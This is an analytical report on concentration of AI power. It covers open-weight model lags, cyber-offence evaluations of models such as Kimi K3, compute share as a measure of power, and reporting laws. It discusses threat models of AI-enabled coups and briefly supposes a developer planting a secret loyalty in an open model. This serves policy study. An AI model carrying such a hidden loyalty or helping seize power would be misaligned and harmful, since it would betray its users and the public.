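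Distillation is no help at all against a company that keeps its best model to itself, because nobody outside can question it.

### How many months behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index, finds the first public closed model to reach that score, and counts the days between the two. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, and the overall leader was Claude Fable 5.2 with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

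The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, but it has grown by a day every day since, as it does after each release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, about 100 days before those of K3.1 Pro, so the lag would have grown to about 195 days if no better open model had appeared in between. Measuring the lag on release day therefore makes open models look more competitive than they usually are.

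Estimates of the average lag over longer periods are slightly higher. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) bases its figure on Epoch AI's index from January to May. Epoch's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of task that models can complete. In Mozilla's analysis, that length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the lag would disappear in about eleven months. But in METR's own newer trend, the length doubles about every 3.6 months for the best models, and at that rate open models aren't catching up.

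All these comparisons are with models sold to the public. If Anthropic's staff were at least two months ahead of its customers when Fable 5.1 came out, as they were in December, they had a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro at least five months before Raschka's comparison.

The lag also depends on the kind of work. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 led a public vote on website code. Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points on professional tasks graded by experts, which means it would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Mozilla warns that the developers ran most of these tests.

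Hacking is the best-studied AI skill with obvious political uses. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI had estimated a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

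Open models may not be further behind in cybersecurity than in general. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cybersecurity than overall. It rated the model's overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

The newest result is from 8 December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, so limited access kept this level of ability from the general public for about five months. Outsiders could then download a comparable model without the safeguards that a closed developer can impose.

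| Field | Open model | Closed model or period it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 months |
| General, Edwards and Emberson | Best available, January to May 2026 | Various | 4 months on average |
| General, CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Cybersecurity, CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
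| Cybersecurity, AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, depending on the test | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Best closed models of the spring | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | about 5 months |

### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI (2026) gives a better idea of what the weaker model fails to do than a lag in months does. They published it on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights.

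ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn known weaknesses, the 41 browser software vulnerabilities mentioned earlier, into working attacks, with partial credit for partial progress. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. The American models gained full control of the target in about half of the cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

In the other test, the model had to break into a simulated company network through a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten.

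An attacker may be able to make up for a weaker model with more attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will succeed, which is about as good as one attempt by the best closed model. Real defenders might notice the failures, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding that AI attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Repetition also doesn't help with tasks the model can't do at all, which seem to include the hardest exploits for Kimi K3. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and the ExploitBench result comes from a single set of tasks.

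The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the public versions would have been less useful to an attacker. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore exaggerate the gap between what a criminal could do with Kimi K3 and with a public American model. The comparison is about right for judging the risk that a developer's own staff might misuse its model, because they could switch the safeguards off too.

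A model behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in November that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The model identified the weaknesses from patches that had not yet reached users.

### Who uses open models

Nobody can count how often people run the models they have downloaded, so researchers use substitutes such as the number of downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day. For many comparisons they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps downloading them automatically.

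The researchers measured concentration with the HHI and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same share and approaches 1 if one holder has everything. The Gini coefficient reflects inequality among the smaller holders more than the HHI does. Both measures fell substantially after 2022 and started to rise again in 2025 for models, developers and countries. The HHI had peaked in 2021 at around 3,000 for developers and around 6,000 for countries.

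Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of model downloads before late 2022. Afterwards, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 grew from 20% to more than half, as thousands of volunteers adapted image generators and other models. In 2025, Chinese developers gained share. Among models less than a year old, they had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%, while most of the rest went to individuals and international online groups. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had 14%.

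These figures make the supply look more diverse than it is. Three organisations that mostly repackage other developers' models to run more efficiently had over 22% of recent downloads. Their users still depend on the original developers for the next generation of models. Longpre and colleagues can instead credit such downloads to the original developer. Both methods are defensible, depending on whether the aim is to measure who distributes models or who develops them.

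Most downloaded models are also very small. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, while the mean was 20.8 billion because a minority of users chose much larger ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 7,000 times the median. The download study is therefore good evidence that many people can use and modify AI, but weak evidence that they have models close to the frontier.

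Data from OpenRouter are better on that point because its customers often use very large models. According to Mozilla, eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese. But Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter data because the platform has a limited selection of models and users, and is skewed towards models that are hard to get elsewhere.

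Use of open models has also boomed outside OpenRouter. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. The comparison leaves out ChatGPT and five months of growth at OpenAI. Longpre and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Open models have probably gained a good deal since then, but their current share of all AI use can't be determined from OpenRouter or Fireworks data.

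### When diffusion comes too late or reaches too few

Concentration of frontier AI would no longer be a warning sign if the people who might have to resist its owners could run comparable open models, at sufficient scale, before the owners acted. Current figures on how far open models lag behind the frontier and how often they are downloaded are not enough to establish that they could.

The most obvious problem is the number of copies an organization can run. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and just holding them in memory takes 18 H100s. A university or a city government could afford that, but Anthropic had enough chips at the end of 2025 for tens of thousands of copies of a model that size. In Mozilla's survey of developers, the most common obstacle to using open models was the cost of infrastructure or compute, which 27% named. Only 17% said the models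 weren't good enough.

Smaller models need fewer chips, but they are weaker. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one chip is 23 points below. Gomes expects falling prices to help only partly, because countries without chips would buy cheap AI from foreign platforms and come to depend on them.

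It is harder to judge whether followers would catch up in time. A lag of three to seven months would be too long if the leader needed only a few weeks to disable its opponents' computers or take over a government. The same lag would matter more if progress at the frontier sped up. Followers also need time to put a new model to use. Longpre and colleagues find that new models are growing faster than the models people download, and suggest that the delay between developing a model and deploying it may exceed a year. That estimate is rough, but a court or an army could easily take longer than a software company to adopt a model.

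A short lag is more reassuring when the route to power is slower. If a company tried to make governments dependent on its AI over several years, its customers could switch to an open model four months behind, provided they had kept the staff and chips to run it.

Diffusion also depends on developers, who can change what they release. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities because of fears about AI-powered attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The precaution looks sensible, and the model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, but it means that Moonshot decides which abilities spread. Governments can also intervene. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it, and China has drafted the licensing rules described earlier.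 Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that relying on open models is more practical and more politically exposed than generally assumed.

Raschka's figures show how much open models rely on Chinese developers to stay near the frontier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its weights had been public for only two days. If the Chinese releases stopped, everyone could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date. Frontier capabilities are doubling every four months, so a model level with the leaders today would be behind by a factor of eight after a year.

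A few sources can also spread the same flaw widely. If a developer planted a secret loyalty in a popular open model, the loyalty could end up in thousands of organisations that believed they were independent of one another. Open weights let outside researchers look for such a flaw, which they can't do with a closed model, but the researchers often can't inspect the training data. Longpre and colleagues find that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

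### Four futures for the market

Whether diffusion lasts will depend partly on economics. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. The table's last column adds data that would point to each market.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Signs in the data |
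|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Short lags in every field; new developers reach the frontier on modest budgets; closed models lose their price premium |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | Prices converge, but the same few developers make all the best models |
| Specialized Frontiers | For general work only | Little | A short general lag, with long lags that persist in particular fields |
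| Big AI | No | A lot | The lag and the price premium grow with each generation |

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Customers on OpenRouter are willing to switch models, which suggests that models are becoming interchangeable for at least some work. But Anthropic could still find customers for Fable 5 even though Kimi K3 was only two points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 30% as much, by Mozilla's figures. This suggests that buyers don't regard the two as the same product. Leading the field takes a lot of capital, as Anthropic's spending shows, but following a few months behind takes less. It is unclear whether followers could keep up if the leaders stopped selling the models that followers learn from.

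According to Gahntz, only the Big AI scenario would justify frontier developers' current valuations, because only in that scenario can they expect oligopoly profits. Investors who buy in at those valuations are therefore betting that open models won't catch up in the ways that matter to customers. They may be wrong, and cheap open models could ruin a developer without weakening the hyperscalers it rents computing power from.

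Specialized Frontiers may be better for European industry, Gahntz's main concern, than for political safety. A general index could show open models almost level with the best closed ones while one company kept a long lead in hacking, persuasion or AI research. How far open models lag in those fields would then be a much more useful warning than the general index, but only cybersecurity has anything like a regular public series of measurements.

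Even in the Generic AI scenario, the companies that control compute today would keep much of that power. Gahntz expects chip makers and compute providers to win in all four scenarios, and Europe's cheap, interchangeable models would still run on the hyperscalers' infrastructure. A government that could order the hyperscalers to drop a customer could stop that customer from running an open model at scale, although the customer would still have the weights.

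## Does a share of compute measure power?

To get power from AI chips, a company has to turn compute into capable models, get useful work out of those models, and use that work to change what other people and institutions do. Owning a fifth of the world's AI chips therefore doesn't give a company any fixed amount of power. Compute share is a good warning sign only if all three steps usually succeed and work about equally well for different owners.

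There is still a good case for using compute share to measure power. People can count chips and withhold them. Chips are also scarce, so one developer's purchase leaves fewer for everyone else, which isn't true of published methods or open weights. And a shortage of chips limits both the experiments a developer can run to improve its models and the number of copies it can put to work.

Compute is also much more concentrated than income. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns even 1% of the world's income and no country earns more than a quarter, whereas Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If AI replaces workers and soldiers, compute could be a better guide to future power than income.

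### From chips to capable models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how much of a model's ability comes from compute. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

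y is the score as a fraction. The period term captures methods that the whole field learned, the developer term captures what one company does better than others with the same compute, and the remainder captures differences between individual models. Ten times more training compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, which raises a score of 50% to about 69%, or a score of 90% to about 95%.

Compute accounts for most of the performance of frontier models. Its share was 77% for the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The top models' training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over that period, while shared improvements in method were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

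Compute predicts scores much less well away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32% of the differences in scores. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others in their use of compute. Even with differences between developers removed, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

The frontier result also has weaknesses. It relies mainly on one test, on which GPT-4.5 scored highest although many users found the model disappointing. It counts only the compute used in training runs. The result is old for this field, and Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests efficiency has mattered more since then.

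Efficiency has been improving faster. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. For language models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year. A newer estimate, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is about sixfold a year.

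If the computation needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 17,000 next year and 2,800 the year after. Chips also deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, so the price of a billion-dollar training run would fall to about $16 million in two years. Any danger threshold defined as a number of chips or FLOP therefore goes out of date quickly.

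A share of compute holds up better. When everyone adopts a better method, everyone's chips become more productive and their relative positions stay the same. Efficiency distorts the picture only when a developer keeps its methods to itself. If methods improve sixfold a year, a developer whose methods are three months ahead gets

6^(3/12) ≈ 1.6

times as much out of each chip as its rival. OpenAI was using about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. A secret three-month lead in methods would have been enough to cancel that advantage, and no list of chip users would have shown it.

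Large developers may also gain more from better methods than small ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on individual innovations, most of which gave small benefits regardless of the size of the training run. Together they were worth less than a factor of ten, roughly 10% of the total improvement. The paper identifies two changes that help more as compute grows. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. So a sixfold rate measured on large models may be too optimistic for someone with a few hundred chips.

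### Where small budgets catch up

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (July 2026), Fogelson, Brown and colleagues asked whether a developer on a small fixed budget would eventually catch up with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods, but the big spender's effective compute grows faster. Whether the small developer catches up depends on how one measures performance.

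Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap eventually disappears and "mighty" if it persists. Let P(C) be the performance that a developer gets from effective compute C. If both start with C₀, and their compute grows each year by factors a and b, with b larger than a and both above 1, the measure is meek when

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as the number of years t grows.

Any measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers end up close to the maximum. Under some conditions on its shape, a measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C. Very few useful abilities would grow that slowly. In base ten, log log C rises from 1 to 2 only when C rises from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

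This example uses the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated to show how two measures of the same models can disagree. Suppose both developers start with a score of 50%, and better methods and chips multiply each developer's effective compute by 7.8 a year (6 × 1.3). The large developer also triples its spending every year.

| Years | Small developer's score | Large developer's score | Gap in points | Small developer's errors for each error by the large one |
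|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 74.7% | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 80.4% | 89.7% | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 97.14% | 99.55% | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.91% | 99.998% | 0.1 | 43 |

After ten years the scores are almost equal, but the small developer's model makes 43 times as many mistakes. A programmer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours would hardly notice the difference by then. One who wants to hand over longer and longer projects would notice it more every year. If an agent makes a mistake in a fraction ε of its steps, and one mistake ruins the project, the longest project it completes with probability q has about

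n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

steps. For a 50% chance of success, an error rate of 1% allows about 69 steps and an error rate of 0.1% allows about 690. This is why METR's time horizon, which has no maximum, can show a growing gap between two models whose scores on a fixed test are converging.

Chess is the paper's most helpful example. Chess programs can keep improving with more compute, perhaps indefinitely, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Extra compute therefore gives a program a large advantage against other programs but no further advantage against people.

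Much the same probably applies to political uses of AI. Performance at reading a population's messages or recognising faces in a crowd has a natural maximum, so a government with modest compute may soon do these things about as well as one with a hundred times more. Breaking into computers that AI also defends has no such maximum, and the side with more compute could keep its advantage. Cotra expects more of public life to involve this kind of contest. Auditors would need AI to keep up with automated fraud, software makers would need it to patch vulnerabilities in time, and police would need it against intelligent drones. If this is right, compute share is a better guide to power in a contest between AI users than to power over people who have no AI.

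The convergence result is also about the long run. In the example, the gap in scores widens until the second year before it starts to close, and the later narrowing would not matter to a group that had already seized power in the second year. Fogelson and colleagues also assume that better methods reach everyone. If the leaders keep them secret, small developers take longer to catch up, though they still catch up on meek measures as long as some progress is shared.

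### From models to useful work

Compute share is easiest to interpret when an owner uses chips to do more tasks rather than to do each task better, because twice the chips can run twice as many copies of a model. But owners have already committed many of their chips to other uses, such as advertising and recommendation systems or contracts with tenants. Meta could switch its chips from running Facebook and Instagram to running AI agents, but it would lose some of the advertising revenue that pays for the chips.

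Political scientists have had a similar argument about countries. The usual index of national power, the Composite Index of National Capability, adds up each state's share of the same resources Ray and Singer used, such as soldiers, steel and population. Michael Beckley objected in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such indices count what a country has without subtracting what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. They therefore exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries. Nineteenth-century China had a far larger population than Britain and, for much of the period, a larger economy, yet it lost both Opium Wars.

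Beckley multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person as a rough measure of what is left over. If two countries have equal GDP, the one with a tenth of the other's population scores ten times as high. This measure predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than the usual indicators. When Beckley substituted it into recent statistical studies from leading journals, most of them fitted their data better.

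Subtracting compute committed to other uses changes the ranking of AI companies too. Google owned far more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI were using similar amounts. The amount used for frontier work probably better predicts which company will lead over several years, since a company can't neglect its main business for that long. In an emergency lasting a few weeks, the amount owned might matter more, because a company that expected to gain lasting power could easily afford to lose a month of advertising revenue.

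### From useful work to power over others

Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as a relation in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. By this definition, an actor has power only in relation to someone else, and a chip is at most something that A might use to influence B. David Baldwin, in *Power and International Relations* (2016), warns against treating power as a single quantity and against equating it with resources such as money, and measuring power by a share of compute does both.

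The proposed AI Power Disparity Index tries to avoid these mistakes by describing each relationship separately. For a party A with power over a party B, it follows Dahl and would record A's resources (the "bases" of power), the means by which A uses them, the scope of B's behaviour that A can affect, and how much A can change it. It would also record what A gives up by using its power and what B would lose by resisting. The table applies these dimensions to two parties with power over Anthropic.

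| Dimension | The US government, June 2026 | SpaceX, as landlord of Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Export-control law | Chips, power and buildings |
| Means | A letter requiring a licence | Notice under the lease, or switching off the site |
| Scope | Who may use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | How much compute Anthropic has |
| Degree | Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours | Partial, since Anthropic has other suppliers |
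| Cost of using the power | Criticism and a lawsuit | About a third of SpaceX's revenue |
| Cost to Anthropic of resisting | Penalties for breaking the law | A legal dispute, with the chips already off |

The government had more power over Anthropic than SpaceX did on nearly every row of the table, though it owned none of the chips involved. A compute share would record only one item in the table, SpaceX's chips.

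The index is still a proposal. Its designers want a panel from universities, companies, governments and civil society to choose the indicators through repeated surveys, which would end when the panel's answers stop changing. Expert judgement can take account of laws and dependence, which chip counts leave out. But it is slower to collect, and panel members might reasonably disagree about how much power a relationship gives when nobody has yet tested it. The index would probably work better as a yearly check on the compute figures than as a warning sign.

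Kulveit and colleagues describe a shift in power that would not show up in any comparison between AI owners. As AI replaces people's work, voters and consumers could lose influence over governments and markets even if no owner gained on any other. Companies that profit from the replacement would also have money to lobby governments and shape public opinion in favour of further replacement. If a hundred companies each had 1% of the world's compute, the HHI would be only 100, but most people could still lose their say in how society is run.

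### Three hard cases

CoreWeave owned the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s at the end of 2025, more than SpaceXAI was using, but it has no frontier model. Its power is mostly the ability to refuse service, which is weak because two customers supply 65% of its revenue. On this evidence, its compute share greatly overstates its political importance. But open-weight models make a chip owner without its own model less harmless than it was when the best models were all closed. At 18 H100s per copy, CoreWeave's fleet has room for roughly 47,000 copies of the open-weight model Kimi K3. If CoreWeave broke its contracts and had the staff to manage the change, it could have a large AI workforce only a few months behind the frontier.

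A table of chip ownership could show a government with no chips even if it has the legal power to give orders to chip owners. Counting chips by which state has legal authority over them helps, but it treats all legal authority as equally usable. A president with obedient agencies and a weak legislature can do much more with the same laws than a president whom courts regularly overrule. That difference is visible in court rulings and appointments but not in chip counts.

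The third case is a small stock of chips that a state controls directly and uses for surveillance, where their use matters far more than their number. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 billion operations to process one token of text, so an H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could process about 10,000 tokens a second. A thousand H100s could process about 860 billion tokens a day. In a country of 100 million people, that is 8,600 tokens, or more than 6,000 words, per person per day, which would cover most people's private messages. A thousand chips were about 0.006% of the compute running at the end of 2025, far too little to affect any index. The state would still need access to the messages and police to act on what it learned, but many authoritarian governments already have both.

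### Heads of government and company leaders

In a November 2026 post for Forethought's newsletter, nonplus estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. By this estimate, heads of government play a part in more than half of the risk, which makes companies' compute a less obvious thing to watch than it would be if company leaders were the main danger. The two routes that contribute the most are that an autocracy could overtake the democracies in AI, and that the leader of a democracy could form an alliance with a leading AI company.

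Routes through company leaders add up to about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third of the total. The figure is low mainly because the company's own government is an obstacle. It is unclear whether the 8 points include the partnership between a company and a head of government. If they do, the estimate for companies acting alone is even lower.

Company compute shares would leave out much of what matters on both of the largest routes. A head of government and a company can form an alliance without anyone buying or moving a chip. Evidence of it would be in contracts, appointments and the government's treatment of rival developers.

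If an autocracy were catching up, the figures by country would at least change, but a concentration index such as the HHI might give the wrong signal. The United States has 72% of the world's compute and China has 10%, so together they contribute about 5,280 points to the HHI. If the split became 50% and 40%, their contribution would fall to 4,100, and AI would look less concentrated as China drew closer. The contribution would still be 4,100 if China then had the 50% and the United States the 40%.

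A head of government may also need less AI than a company would. *the easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that senior leaders who seize power mainly need possible opponents to do nothing, and don't need most officials to help. If each step is ambiguous enough, a subordinate who resists has a lot to lose and little hope of success, and by the time the leader acts openly the outcome may be settled. AI that identifies likely opponents, or does the jobs of the few officials who must actively cooperate, could be enough for this, and neither use requires a large share of the world's chips.

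All these probabilities are personal judgements. nonplus mixes gut estimates with the results of a simple model, and the model's inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The ranges are wide, and there are no past cases to check them against. The estimates are useful mainly because they show the reasoning clearly enough for others to dispute particular steps.

*new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post introducing the 80,000 Hours profile, describes a split between people who mostly fear a takeover by the head of an AI company and people who mostly fear one by a head of state. Others worry more about economic forces that would empower a few people who never sought power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* includes the leaders of frontier AI projects among the most likely plotters, along with heads of state and military officials.

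Much of the disagreement is about whether a government would notice a dangerous company in time. In Cotra's scenario, a secretive leader could pull ahead too quickly for the government to notice. The 8 points depend on the government seeing the danger and acting on it. If companies were twice as likely to get past their governments as nonplus thinks, and nothing else changed, their routes would account for about 16 points out of 31, or about half of the risk. Company compute would then deserve much closer attention, especially the compute a developer uses for its own research, since outsiders know least about how it is used.

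## What do reporting laws reveal about concentration?

Outsiders know little about how developers use their compute, partly because no law requires the companies to tell them. Several governments require reports on AI models or data centres, but they wrote the rules to manage safety, online content or energy use, and nobody could calculate a company's share of the world's compute from the reports. The United States came closest to collecting the necessary figures in 2023, when it ordered companies to report their large computing clusters, but the order lasted less than fifteen months.

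### Who has to report what

The table shows the main rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports, and when | What they report, and to whom | What the public sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, within two weeks | Evidence that the model meets the threshold, to the European Commission | A list of models, without trade secrets | Enforceable since August 2026 |
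| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP; the strictest duties start at $500 million in revenue | Risks from internal use and safety incidents, to the state's emergency office | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same large developers | Safety incidents and main owners, to the financial regulator | Safety frameworks and reports on models | Takes effect in January 2027 |
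| EU energy rules | Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, every year | Owner, operator, power, energy and water use, to an EU database | Totals by country | In force |
| Chinese filing rules | Providers of public AI services that could influence opinion, before launch | Safety assessment and sources of training data, to the internet regulator | Names of services and companies | In force |

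The EU rule applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model crosses the threshold or the developer knows that it will. The developer may argue that the model is still not dangerous enough for the strictest rules. The Commission can also designate a model itself, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

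Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as less simple than their title suggests. The public has learned little from the requests so far. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the commissioner in charge did not say which companies had received them. The public also can't always tell what developers have reported. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian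 government health portal.

California's law comes closest to covering unreleased models. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models, normally every three months. But the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, and developers don't have to say how many copies of a model their staff run or how many chips they use. New York amended its law to resemble California's, but developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. They will also have to identify their main owners, which would help show who controls a developer, but not who controls its chips.

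The European energy rules are the only ones in the table that deal with hardware. Their 500-kilowatt threshold corresponds to about 450 H100e, at the roughly 900 H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI. That is low enough to include the thousand-chip surveillance system described earlier, unless its data centre served only defence or civil protection, which the rules exempt. But operators report electrical power without separating AI chips from ordinary servers, and they don't name their tenants. The Commission keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

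China's rules have no compute threshold. A company that builds a model only for its own use doesn't have to file, while an app that relies on someone else's approved model goes through a simpler registration. The published lists contain hundreds of services, far more than the number of Chinese companies that can train a frontier model.

### The American duties of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's October 2023 order, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), included two reporting duties that together could have given the government a good deal of information about concentration. Companies developing or planning to develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to report their training activities, who held the weights, how they protected them and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total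 computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act.

A cluster counted as large if it was in a single data centre, had fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 50,000 H100s counting 8-bit operations, or 100,000 counting 16-bit ones. Even at the lower threshold, a company could have owned twenty data centres with 40,000 H100s each, or 800,000 in all, without reporting any of them. Owners also didn't have to report who was renting the chips, although the administration separately proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

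In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports under the order. Companies would have reported any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP or any large cluster that they planned within the next six months, then answered follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. Advance reporting would have suited a warning system well, because a regulator could have learned of a large cluster before it opened.

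The department never finalized the proposal. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as defunct. Even if the reporting duties had survived, the reports would have gone to the government in confidence. They would have covered some of the largest clusters, but not the total compute needed to calculate shares.

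### The 2026 order and the proposals in Congress

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, defines frontier models by what they can do instead of how much compute they took to train. Officials must create a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered", and developers can ask for a decision while a model is still under development. This could catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but outsiders don't know the threshold, and a model exceptionally good at persuasion or AI research might not meet it. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. The order has no provisions on reporting chips.

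In September, the White House and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill from June that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. If the bill overrode the California and New York laws, outsiders would have even less information unless the federal framework included its own reporting duties.

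OpenAI and Anthropic published their own proposals the same month. OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, evaluate every frontier model before its release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on the agency's staffing. Anthropic (2026) proposed testing, outside evaluators and regular disclosure. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's framework includes a risk report at least every six months and would eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

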